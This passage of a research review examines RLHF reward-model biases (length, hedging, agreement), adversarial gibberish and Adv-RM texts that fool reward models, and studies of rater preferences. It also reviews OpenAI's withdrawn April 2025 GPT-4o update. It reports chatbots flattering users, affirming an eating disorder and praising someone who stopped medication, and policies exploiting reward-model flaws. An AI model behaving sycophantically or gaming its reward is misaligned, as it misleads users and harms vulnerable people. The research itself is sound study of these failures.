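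The overcorrection may matter little in practice. Fein and colleagues found the direction in each reward model's internal activations that separates long answers from short ones, and subtracted it. This raised the Allen Institute model's accuracy on specially written pairs with padded answers from 56% to 76%. They then used each reward model, with and without the correction, to pick the best of 64 ordinary model-written answers to mathematics questions. Average accuracy rose only from 62.1% to 62.8%, and the whole gain came from the DeBERTa model. The other four changed by at most 0.2 points.

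Hedging produced larger effects. The researchers added phrases such as "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" to some answers. On multiple-choice mathematics, the Skywork Llama model scored a hedged right answer above a plainly stated wrong one only 27% of the time. When the answer was wrong, it scored the hedged version above the plain one in fewer than 1% of cases, although admitting doubt about a wrong answer is better than asserting it. Subtracting the hedging direction removed nearly all of the penalty for hedging and barely changed benchmark accuracy.

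The test for agreement used only questions that the reward model scored correctly without help. When the user's message suggested a wrong answer, the reward models favoured agreeing with it between 24% and 63% of the time. Subtracting a direction did not fix this, because it also reduced agreement with users who were right. In the worst case, the Allen Institute model's agreement with a user's correct suggestion fell from 96% to 28% on mathematics questions that it had got wrong without help.

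Fein and colleagues also found two smaller biases. Scores depended on the right answer's position among the options. For the Skywork Llama model, accuracy on mathematics questions differed by 24 points between listing the right answer first and listing it last, but the difference was about 3 points or less on the other three question sets. Scores also varied with how closely a text resembled the writing of particular language models. All five reward models gave somewhat higher scores to text typical of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with correlations of 0.18 to 0.37, but the average correlation across ten language models was only about 0.1.

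### Disagreement with the training labels

A reward model can also contradict the labels it learned from. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) measured this with 160,800 comparisons of replies, which Anthropic had published to help developers train helpful and harmless assistants. A small OpenAssistant reward model agreed with the human labels 57% of the time when trained without these comparisons and 74% when trained with them. The version trained with them therefore still contradicted 26% of its training labels, including 8% that the other version had matched.

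The 26% overstates the reward models' error rate, because many of the human labels they contradicted were probably noise. Revel and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo assess every reply for helpfulness and harmlessness, and in 73% of pairs it found no difference. Where it did find one, it agreed with the human label in 86% of the pairs that both reward models had scored as the annotators did, but in only 34% of the pairs on which both had contradicted the annotators. GPT-4 Turbo may make some of the same errors as the reward models. Still, the highest human agreement rate in Casper and colleagues' survey was 77%, so 74% is about as much as one could expect from a reward model.

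Training on this data moved the scores in the intended direction. With other features held constant, harmless replies scored 0.85 points lower than harmful ones before training and 2.09 points higher afterwards, while the bonus for eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81.

The researchers also had a language model rewrite 1% of the pairs in a different tone while keeping the meaning. The change in tone had a modest effect on the reward model. Its agreement with the labels fell by three points, and the odds of a new disagreement rose by 12% to 13% when the rewrite made the preferred reply less positive or the rejected one more positive.

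### Benchmark scores

The standard measure of a reward model is its accuracy on answers of known quality. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder version of the most widely used test. It has 1,865 prompts, most of them from real users. In five of its six categories, the reward model must score one good answer above three bad ones, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time. The sixth category, ties, has questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow.

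Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the Skywork Llama model in Fein and colleagues' audit, had the highest average score, 84.1%. It scored 98% at recognising answers that stay on topic and 97% on safety, but 85% on factual accuracy, 78% on mathematics and 66% on following precise instructions, such as avoiding a certain letter. A year later, it was still the highest-scoring conventional reward model in the comparison in *Skill-RM* (2026).

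The RM-Bench benchmark tests for style bias more directly. In its hard category, the right answer is plainer or shorter than the wrong one. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) lists results for many reward models. Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B, a leading model in 2024, scored 92% on the easy category and 48% on the hard one, slightly worse than chance. The Skywork Llama model scored 97% and 87%, and a version trained on 40 million comparisons scored 98% and 94%. The style biases of 2023 and 2024 are therefore a poor guide to the best reward models of 2026.

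It is less clear whether a higher benchmark score leads to a better policy. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reported that, among top models, higher scores on the first RewardBench correlated with worse results after RLHF. Across 113 reward models, Malik and colleagues found a correlation of 0.87 between benchmark score and the quality of the answers selected in best-of-N sampling. When they trained policies with PPO against 17 reward models, very low scores predicted poor policies, but reward models scoring from 50% to 69% produced about equally good ones. It mattered more whether the reward model and the policy shared a base model and had similar training prompts. Without that match, even reward models near the top of the benchmark often failed to improve the policy.

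### Texts built to fool a reward model

Benchmarks use ordinary answers that people or language models wrote, so a high score is weak evidence that a reward model can judge unusual text. Zhang and colleagues used two versions of their search to find gibberish, and had the same Skywork Llama model score eight strings of it for each of 100 prompts. The model almost always scored the gibberish higher than GPT-5's answer to the same prompt.

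| Text | Mean score, Skywork Llama 8B | Beat GPT-5 | Mean score, Skywork Qwen 8B | Beat GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's answers | 17.5 | – | 8.1 | – |
| Random tokens | −3.4 | 0% | −7.9 | 1% |
| Gibberish, first version | 33.6 | 97.6% | 16.9 | 97.9% |
| Gibberish, second version | 43.8 | 100% | 14.8 | 92.9% |

For a prompt requesting a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog, the search produced programming terms repeated among scraps of several languages. This text scored 43.75, while GPT-5's story scored 30.63. Taken literally, the 26-point gap between the highest mean score and GPT-5's mean would imply odds of more than 200 billion to one in favor of a rater choosing the gibberish. Random tokens scored low, so the reward model doesn't reward nonsense in general. The effect could also depend on length. In the first version, against the Llama model, gibberish scored above 30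 at the full 2,048 tokens but only about 7 when cut to 1,792.

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, found less exotic failures. Their method, Adv-RM, searched for bad answers that three leading reward models would score above ordinary ones. Four people, who did not know which method had produced each text, then judged about 50 pairs per method. An attempt succeeded if the reward model gave the higher score to the answer the person considered worse. For comparison, the researchers ran the same test on a policy they had deliberately over-optimised with ordinary RLHF.

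| Reward model | Bad text that scored well | Success rate, Adv-RM | Success rate, over-optimised policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork Gemma 27B | The prompt repeated back | 100% | 20% |
| Llama-Nemotron 70B | Gibberish in the middle of a long answer | 83% | 24% |
| Nemotron 340B | No punctuation | 79% | 18% |

Language models as judges gave less consistent results. For the Llama-Nemotron model, the success rate was 71% with DeepSeek-R1 as the judge and 24% with Llama 405B, perhaps because the texts also fooled the judge. The failures were also fairly specific to each reward model. Texts that fooled one Nemotron model did not fool the other, and only the Skywork model was somewhat vulnerable to texts found by targeting a different model. This supports Bai and colleagues' check with a second reward model, which misses only the flaws that both models share.

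### Which flaws ordinary training would find

A high score for gibberish proves that the reward model is wrong about some texts, but RLHF is unlikely to lead a policy to them. The KL penalty is one obstacle. Suppose the starting model gives each token in a 2,048-token string of gibberish a probability of 1 in 100, which is generous for most nonsense. A policy that always wrote this string would have a KL divergence of

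$$2{,}048 \times \ln 100 \approx 9{,}400$$

from its starting point. With $\beta = 0.05$, the weight in most of Malik and colleagues' PPO runs, the penalty would be about 470 points, far more than the 26 points gained over GPT-5's answers. Gibberish would pay only if $\beta$ were below about 0.003. The exact threshold depends on the scale of the reward model's scores, and some developers do use very small penalties. Zhang and colleagues switched the penalty off.

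Even without a penalty, PPO can reinforce only answers the policy has produced, and a fluent language model almost never produces such strings. The badly over-optimised Reddit summaries from 2020, at a KL divergence of 250, were still recognisably about the original posts. If a policy did start writing gibberish, anyone who read a sample of its output would notice at once. The danger is greater when an outsider supplies the text and nobody reads it, for example if a company uses a reward model to filter web data.

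The failures Adv-RM exposes, such as answers that repeat the prompt or drop punctuation, depart much less from ordinary text, so the KL penalty offers less protection against them. But readers would reject these answers too. The over-optimised policies that Bukharin and colleagues trained for comparison had subtler faults. In a simulated version of the experiment, these policies often gave good answers with minor quirks, such as too much formatting.

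A KL penalty and human inspection both fail to catch padding and a confident tone. Language models already write long, assured answers, so producing more of them adds little KL divergence, and such answers look acceptable to a reader. When Singhal and colleagues tripled the KL penalty, length still accounted for 85% of the remaining gain in reward on WebGPT and 81% on RLCD. People often like these features too, so a reward model that scores them highly may be correctly reproducing its raters' preferences.

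Researchers have traced only the length bias from the comparisons through the reward model to a trained policy. Fein and colleagues tested best-of-N only for length, and Revel and colleagues tested only reward models. Neither group trained a policy, though it is reasonable to expect that one trained against the Skywork Llama model would hedge too little. Bukharin and colleagues did train policies against reward models they had repaired with Adv-RM's examples, and these policies could train for two to three times as many steps before their answers got worse.

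## What human raters reward: agreement, confidence and style

Researchers have studied how much of reward models' bias comes from their raters by examining raters' choices in real training data and by showing people answers that the researchers had already checked for accuracy.

### Agreement in the comparison data

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tried to explain why five chatbots from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta tended to back down when users challenged their answers. When a user responded to an answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. GPT-4 did so least often, on 42%. Developers had trained all five using human feedback, so the raters' preferences were a plausible cause.

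The researchers took 15,000 pairs of replies from the helpfulness part of the comparisons that Anthropic had published. GPT-4 compared the two replies in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, better written or closer to the user's own beliefs. A logistic regression then predicted which reply the crowdworker had chosen:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma\Big(\sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i\Big)$$

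Here $\phi_i$ is 1 if reply A has more of feature $i$, −1 if reply B has more and 0 if GPT-4 found no difference, and $\alpha_i$ is the feature's weight. Using only these few features, the regression predicted 71.3% of choices in pairs held back for testing, almost as many as the 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data, which predicted about 72%.

Other things being equal, raters were more likely to prefer a reply that matched the user's views, and this was consistently among the strongest predictors of their choice. Truthfulness also helped, but no feature changed the probability by more than about six percentage points, for example from 50% to 56%. In analyses that left out some of the data or features, agreement remained one of the strongest predictors, though an authoritative tone was sometimes stronger.

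The measure of agreement was also rather broad. GPT-4 judged which reply agreed better with the user's "preferences, biases, and beliefs", but a good assistant should respect many of a user's preferences. For example, a reply that suggests lentils to a vegetarian would count as agreeing. So some of the measured effect probably comes from raters rewarding replies that did what the user asked.

### Persuasive wrong answers

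In the second test, Sharma and colleagues used 266 known misconceptions. About half came from a set of trick questions and a podcast on health fads, and GPT-4 suggested the rest. In each case, a user stated the misconception and asked for a comment. The researchers sorted the misconceptions into eight levels of difficulty, based on how likely Claude 2 rated each one to be true.

The researchers prepared three answers to each message. One was a short correction written by a person. Another, written by a language model, also explained why the user was wrong. The third agreed with the user, and they made it as convincing as they could. They told a version of Claude 1.3 trained only for helpfulness to argue for the misconception, sampled 4,096 answers and kept the one a reward model scored highest.

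The reward model that Anthropic used to train Claude 2 scored sycophantic answers to misconceptions above short corrections 95% of the time. This is weak evidence that it rewards agreement, because the short corrections gave no reasons and the sycophantic answers gave many. When the corrections included an explanation, the reward model usually scored them higher, but on the hardest misconceptions it still scored the sycophantic answers higher 45% of the time.

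Crowdworkers then compared the sycophantic answers with the explained corrections, with five people judging each pair. They tended to choose the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. (The paper plots these choices without stating the rates.) The crowdworkers were not the people who held the misconceptions, and they were not allowed to look anything up, so the experiment tested whether a stranger can recognise a well-argued falsehood rather than whether people like to hear that they are right. The falsehoods were also far more polished than a typical chatbot's mistakes, so the result is better evidence about whether a skilful sycophantic model could fool raters than about how raters judge the answers they usually see.

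A few of the items are also debatable. One supposed misconception is that class attendance drops when students can watch recorded lectures, a claim some teachers would defend. The researchers called the dataset a proof of concept and acknowledged that some of its statements might be true.

### Confident wording

An authoritative tone was the other feature that stood out in the regression. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested how that tone affects raters' ability to notice errors. They had five language models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to answers, with hidden instructions to sound uncertain or authoritative, or to use simple or complex language. Crowdworkers marked the errors in 1,500 texts, and the researchers carefully checked a sample of 300 themselves. The table leaves out texts where the model refused the request.

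| Instruction to the model | Factual errors, crowdworkers | Factual errors, researchers | Misstated the request, crowdworkers | Misstated the request, researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Sound cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| Sound authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |

Crowdworkers reported fewer errors than the researchers did whatever the tone, but the gap was much wider for the assertive texts than for the cautious ones. Crowdworkers reported factual errors three times as often in the cautious texts as in the assertive ones, while the researchers counted twice as many in the assertive ones. The cautious texts tended to be shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong.

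The researchers' own figures are shaky. The sample of 300 texts covered five sets of instructions, with about 60 texts for each, so 24.6% and 12.5% correspond to about fourteen errors and six. The researchers also knew what they expected to find. The crowdworkers' figures come from many more texts. The crowdworkers were told to check facts on Google or Wikipedia, but they earned £0.60 per pair of texts and a median of more than £13 an hour, so they typically spent less than three minutes on a pair and would surely have caught more errors with more time.

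Raters may give errors little weight in an overall score even when they notice them. In another experiment, with 900 texts, Hosking and colleagues had one group of crowdworkers mark errors and another rate quality from 1 to 5. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the rating most, while factual errors had a much smaller effect. *Style Over Substance* (2025) similarly reports that factually wrong answers were rated above answers that were too short or ungrammatical. It proposed scoring qualities such as accuracy separately, which improved language models' judgements but made no significant difference to crowdworkers' judgements.

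### People discussing their own conflicts

Paid annotators usually have no stake in an answer, but someone who asks a chatbot about a quarrel with a sister has a lot at stake. Cheng, Lee and colleagues studied the second situation in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, March 2026). They first measured how often 11 language models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do, then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States.

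The headline result is that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. That number is the average of the figures for three datasets (48, 51 and 47), and it is probably a difference in percentage points, though the wording suggests a ratio. The paper labels its chart with differences from the human rate, and it compares a 51% rate on one dataset with a human rate of 0%, from which a percentage increase is impossible. On general requests for advice, human advisers endorsed the user's action 39% of the time, and the paper puts the models 48% higher. If that means percentage points, the models endorsed about 87% of actions, more than twice the human rate. If it is a ratio, they endorsed about 58%.

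The 51% comes from 2,000 posts on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The researchers chose only posts on which the community had ruled against the writer, which set the human rate at zero. According to a 2025 preprint of the same title by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, the models had to choose between two verdicts, so a model that guessed at random would also have sided with the writer about half the time. On the advice questions, the rate excludes answers without a clear verdict, which left a median of 885 of the 3,027 questions per model. When the researchers counted every answer, two small models explicitly endorsed users less often than people did, while the others still endorsed them more often.

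The experiments are more relevant to RLHF because they recorded how people rated the answers. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in one of four dilemmas from the Reddit forum and read an answer that either sided with them or told them they were wrong. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot for eight rounds. The table shows the estimated effect of the sycophantic version, in points on a seven-point scale.

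| Experiment | Participants | Belief in being right | Willingness to make amends | Rated quality of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dilemma, tone varied | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 | +0.64 |
| Imagined dilemma, stated source varied | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 | +0.90 |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 | +0.46 |

Willingness to make amends combined apologising, trying to improve the situation and changing one's own behaviour. It fell by 28%, 21% and 10% in the three experiments. In the imagined dilemmas, participants also wrote a message to the other person. Of those who had read the critical answer, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read the sycophantic one. Telling people that the answer came from an AI rather than a person lowered their opinion of it but did not protect them from its influence.

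In the live chat, participants trusted the sycophantic chatbot's competence 8% more and its morals 9% more, and they were 13% more willing to use it again for similar questions. A developer who trained a model on these ratings would reward the answers that made people less likely to apologise.

According to the preprint, though, the other chatbot was instructed to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The Reddit community had agreed with that verdict in the imagined dilemmas, but nobody had judged the conflicts in the live chats, and the researchers had deliberately asked for ambiguous ones. Some participants were presumably in the right and had good reason to mark down a chatbot that condemned them. It is perhaps more surprising that participants rated the chatbot only about half a point lower. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no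 neutral condition, because people tended to read neutral answers as approval.

### Style and votes on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena collects user feedback on a much larger scale. Visitors type a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The operators fit a Bradley-Terry model to the votes to give each language model a single score for all its answers.

In August 2024 the operators tried to separate style from content. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes how they added the differences in length and formatting between the two answers to the statistical model:

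$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\big(s_A - s_B + \gamma \cdot z\big)$$

Here $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the scores of the two language models, $z$ lists the differences in style and $\gamma$ is their estimated effect on votes. The scores then estimate how the models would compare if their answers had the same style. With this adjustment, GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap model whose high rank had puzzled people, fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the largest Llama 3.1 rose. Length had by far the largest effect of the style features.

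In April 2025 Meta announced its Llama 4 models and advertised second place on the Arena for Llama 4 Maverick. An experimental version tuned for conversation had earned that rank, with answers that were long, chatty and full of emojis. Meta had released a different version to the public, which ranked about thirty places lower when the Arena tested it. The Arena's operators complained that Meta should have made the difference clearer, and they tightened their rules on submissions.

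The Maverick episode suggests that a company can gain many places in the rankings by tuning a model to please voters. How much of the gain came from style is unclear, since Meta disclosed little about how the two versions differed. Voters may also have had good reasons to like the experimental version, because a pleasant manner is part of what people want from a chatbot. But readers mistook the ranking for a measure of general ability.

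*Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, describes how the operators later extended the method to emojis and emotional tone after noticing that newer models had become more expressive. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a rival leaderboard that also corrects for length, formatting and how long an answer takes to load. These corrections can go too far, because if better models also tend to write more cheerfully, a regression may attribute some of their real quality to tone. Arena's operators, as the site is now called, warn of this problem and describe their analysis as observational. An experiment would present the same content in two styles, as Hosking and colleagues tried to do with their hidden instructions.

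### From biased raters to a more sycophantic model

A bias among raters may grow, shrink or disappear in training. Suppose agreement has the full six-point effect in the Anthropic data, so raters choose the agreeing answer 56% of the time. A Bradley-Terry reward model would then score that answer about 0.24 higher than the correcting one. If the starting model writes both equally often, training with a KL weight of $\beta = 0.1$ would raise the share of agreeing answers to about 92%. But raters also reward truthfulness. If truthfulness raises the correcting answer's score as much as agreement raises the other's, the scores are equal and training leaves the share unchanged. If truthfulness raises the score slightly more, training makes the model less sycophantic.

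Sharma and colleagues found that optimising answers against the Claude 2 reward model could make a chatbot either more or less sycophantic. Chatbots repeated a user's mistake about who had written a poem less often under best-of-N sampling with up to 32 answers, but more often during the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2. Best-of-N also made them less likely to give in to a wrong answer that the user had suggested. Reinforcement learning made feedback on a piece of writing depend more on whether the user liked it. The two methods started from different models, so a reward model alone doesn't determine the outcome.

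Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so earlier stages of training must have contributed. The researchers argue that a reward model that strongly discouraged sycophancy would have removed it. In a further test that supports this argument, they took 4,096 answers from a model instructed to be sycophantic and used the reward model to select the best. For the hardest misconceptions, the selected answer was still sycophantic about 75% of the time. A perfect judge would have had to select a sycophantic answer only about 25% of the time, so in roughly half of these cases the reward model selected a sycophantic answer when a truthful one was available.

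If measures of sycophancy rise and fall separately, they may not measure the same thing. In *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) identified five main ways researchers define sycophancy in practice, and criticised the field for not checking how people perceive the answers.

The conditions under which training amplifies agreement are the subject of a mathematical analysis by Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. Consider a message in which the user states a false belief, and let $p$ be the share of the starting model's answers that agree with it. Let $m_1$ be the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over those agreeing answers and $m_0$ the same average over the correcting ones. If training reaches the optimum of the usual RLHF objective, the new share $p'$ satisfies

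$$p' - p = \frac{p(1-p)(m_1 - m_0)}{p\,m_1 + (1-p)\,m_0}$$

Agreement increases exactly when $m_1$ is larger than $m_0$. If the starting model nearly always corrects the user, $p(1-p)$ is close to zero and moderate differences in score have little effect. Because of the exponential, a few very high scores can outweigh the average. Suppose every correcting answer scores 1, nine in ten agreeing answers score 0, and the tenth, which is unusually persuasive, scores 2. Starting from an even split, training with $\beta = 1$ lowers the share of agreeing answers to 38%. Training with $\beta = 0.25$, which allows much stronger optimisation, raises it to 85%. A developer who tested only the model trained with $\beta = 1$ would conclude that the reward model reduces sycophancy.

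The analysis also shows that a Bradley-Terry model that fits raters' choices exactly gives agreeing answers a higher average score only if the average log-odds of choosing them are positive. A simple majority is not enough. If raters choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten but only 1% of the time in the tenth, they choose agreement 54% of the time overall. The average log-odds are still slightly negative, so answers that correct the user get the higher average score.

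Shapira and colleagues tested how often publicly available reward models favour agreement, using factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged a right one. For each message, a language model wrote 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the error, and the reward models scored them. Agreement had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the messages. As N grew, best-of-N selection made the chosen answers more sycophantic on those messages and less sycophantic on the rest.

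Part of that result was almost bound to happen, since the researchers grouped the messages by the reward model's scores and then selected answers by those scores. The test isn't circular, because the answers used for grouping came from a different model. Their comparison across all the messages is more direct evidence of amplification, since a model was more sycophantic after PPO training than before it. But they did not collect human ratings, so only their mathematical argument supports the link from raters to the reward model's scores.

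Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 versions from five families of open models, from the base model through training on example answers and preference training to the final release. Base models seldom dropped a stated answer because the user objected, but every later version did. When the objection named an alternative answer, most of these versions gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones. This result places the behaviour after pretraining, but it doesn't single out human preferences as the cause, because the later stages begin with training on example answers, before any comparisons are used.

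There is less evidence that training amplifies raters' preference for confident answers. Hosking and colleagues found that Llama 2 13B, which was trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command 52B at the same rated quality. Cohere had also used preference scores, but without reinforcement learning on the model's own answers. The researchers called this finding preliminary because the two models differ in many other ways.

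The effect may also depend on who rates the answers. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that a reward model will favour agreement more if the person who wrote the message also rates the answers, because someone who holds a misconception will tend to prefer an answer that shares it. Users who give ordinary feedback are rating replies to their own messages, as were the crowdworkers in Anthropic's published comparisons. In the test with 266 misconceptions, the raters were people who had not written the messages, and they mostly preferred the truth. The two studies differ too much in other respects to show whether this explains the result.

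## The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI trained a version of ChatGPT partly on users' ratings of the replies they received, and withdrew it within days because it flattered people too much. This is the best-documented case of feedback training going wrong in a commercial product. OpenAI published two explanations, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) later interviewed more than 40 current and former employees for their New York Times article, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*.

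The update changed GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Over the weekend, as Nolan (2025) reported, users posted examples of ChatGPT's overly positive replies on social media. One user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential".

Other replies were more worrying. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a user who pretended to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations celebrating hunger pangs and dizziness, and ChatGPT supplied them. A Verge report reposted by techyes describes a screenshot of ChatGPT praising someone who said they had stopped taking medication and were hearing radio signals. A Verge editor who entered the same text got a more measured reply, so the screenshots are poor evidence of how common such replies were.

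Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI edited the system prompt, the hidden instructions that the model receives before each conversation. Fortune (2025) reported that, according to a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator, the earlier prompt told the model to match the user's tone. The edit was a stopgap, and on Monday 28 April OpenAI began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, a process that took about 24 hours.

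### OpenAI's explanation

OpenAI published its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on 29 April. The company wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. It published a longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on 2 May.

OpenAI builds an update by testing many small changes separately and then combining them. The model then learns from several reward signals at once, which cover whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether users like them, and whether they follow the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. The April update combined changes to how OpenAI used feedback, memory of past chats and more recent data. One was an additional reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

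Each change had looked beneficial alone. In OpenAI's explanation, the changes together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

Rewards can combine in this way even when each change is harmless alone. Suppose an honest answer leads a flattering one by 0.7 in total reward, and each of two changes cuts that lead by 0.4. If the starting model writes both answers equally often, training with a KL weight of $\beta = 0.1$ gives these results:

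| Changes made | Honest answer's lead | Share of flattering answers after training |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.7 | 0.1% |
| Either one | 0.3 | 5% |
| Both | −0.1 | 73% |

An engineer who tested the changes one at a time would see a small increase in flattery, or might miss it. The numbers are invented because OpenAI has not published its weights.

OpenAI called its explanation an "early assessment". It wrote that each change "may have played a part" and that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift. To measure the effect of the thumbs signal, OpenAI would have to train the same update without it and compare the two models. It has published no such experiment. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report more firmly that OpenAI's teams examined what went into the update and found that they had given too much weight to exchanges users liked, but the article includes no measurements.

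Other factors may have contributed. OpenAI wrote that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. According to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, Aidan McLaughlin of OpenAI blamed a system message, while his colleague Joanne Jang said the company had used feedback without "enough nuance". A bad system prompt and a badly weighted reward could easily have made each other worse.

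It is also unclear how new the thumbs signal was. The first account describes thumbs ratings as a routine part of teaching OpenAI's models, but the second calls the signal an additional reward. That surprised Willison, in a note also titled *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, because OpenAI had been collecting the ratings for a couple of years.

OpenAI was already training on users' preferences before April. According to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by the blogger ziyunli in *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*, GPT-4o had learned from head-to-head comparisons that ChatGPT showed to users millions of times a day, a method that staff called "local user preference optimization". Prerelease versions that relied heavily on these signals improved little on internal tests of science and reasoning, and some staff warned that overusing the signals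 could make the model unsafe. The April reward therefore probably increased an existing reliance on users' approval.

### Why the checks before release failed

OpenAI's second account lists four kinds of check that an update like this one goes through.

| Check | What it examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Mathematics, coding, chat and personality, on fixed sets of prompts | Generally good |
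| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus topics such as suicide and health | Did not stop the launch |
| Hands-on expert testing | How the model felt to use | Some testers thought it "slightly off" |
| A/B test | Ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage among a small share of users | Users liked it |

None of the checks before release measured sycophancy. OpenAI was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance, but had not made that research part of the release process. The lack of a sycophancy check was a serious omission, because OpenAI had already instructed models not to be sycophantic in its Model Spec, and Anthropic had built a test for sycophancy in 2022.

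According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI had narrowed many candidates to a handful and tested them on some users. Four employees said that users preferred the answers from one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. The Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, objected that HH was too prone to prolonging conversations and validating users. OpenAI released it anyway and later said this was "the wrong call".

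The two sources differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told the Times that the Model Behavior team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If the employees are right, staff had identified the problem before launch but had no sycophancy score to weigh against the A/B results.

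The A/B test was poorly suited to finding this fault because it measured users' approval, which OpenAI had already trained the model to win. Such a test can expose a reward model that predicts ratings badly, since users will mark down answers that only the reward model scores highly. But if users give a thumbs-up to flattery, a more flattering model does better on the test. The test compared the proxy reward with human ratings, but the gap was between human ratings and the true reward.

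Test users liked a model that the public ridiculed, possibly because a thumbs-up applies to only one answer. Praise that is pleasant once can become tiresome after a few days. Someone rating a single reply also can't see that ChatGPT is calling other people's ideas brilliant too, which became obvious once people shared screenshots. The complaints came from OpenAI's most vocal users, so many others may still have liked the update. OpenAI gave no figures for the A/B test or for ratings after the launch.

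### Sycophancy measurements after the rollback

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let behaviour problems block a launch even when A/B test results looked good. It also said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction when using feedback.

The rollback only partly solved the problem. OpenAI went back to a late-March version known internally as GG, and kept it partly because it had improved in mathematics, science and coding. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had already complained that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries count GG among them. The company replaced GPT-4o as the default model in August 2025.

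The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that OpenAI scored answers to realistic conversations for sycophancy and used the scores as a reward in training GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o. On a fixed set of test messages, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, the fast version of GPT-5 scored 0.052 and the reasoning version scored 0.040, with lower scores meaning less sycophancy. In early A/B tests of the fast version, sycophantic replies were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users.

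That is a large improvement, but OpenAI doesn't say whether the scorer that supplied the reward also judged the results. If it did, GPT-5 could have learned to avoid only the sycophancy that the scorer recognises. The commentary *GPT-5s Are Alive* makes a similar objection, that punishing visible sycophancy could teach a model to hide it better, but still counts the end of blatant flattery as a real short-term gain.

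Later in 2025, OpenAI worked on a related problem, how its models respond to people in distress. *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) describes an update of 3 October, made with advice from more than 170 mental health experts. OpenAI reported 65% to 80% fewer replies that fell short of its standards for these conversations. These figures can't be compared directly with the sycophancy scores because they measure how well the model responds to people in crisis.

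### User feedback after the incident

OpenAI continued to train on what users like. The GPT-5 system card describes a router that chooses between the fast and reasoning models and learns continuously from signals including users' preferences and measured correctness. Some users found GPT-5 cold. In October 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

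In December, Altman asked for "better use of user signals" to improve ChatGPT. These signals included one-click feedback, according to *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025), the Journal report that ziyunli quotes. The reporters write that Altman believed OpenAI had dealt with the worst effects of the approach and could now benefit from its power to increase engagement. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had considered users' liking for GPT-4o's warmth when it developed GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and that users could now adjust the warmth themselves. Such a setting gives people the tone they want without making it everyone's default, but it doesn't prevent a warm model from agreeing with a user who is wrong.

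### Court filings

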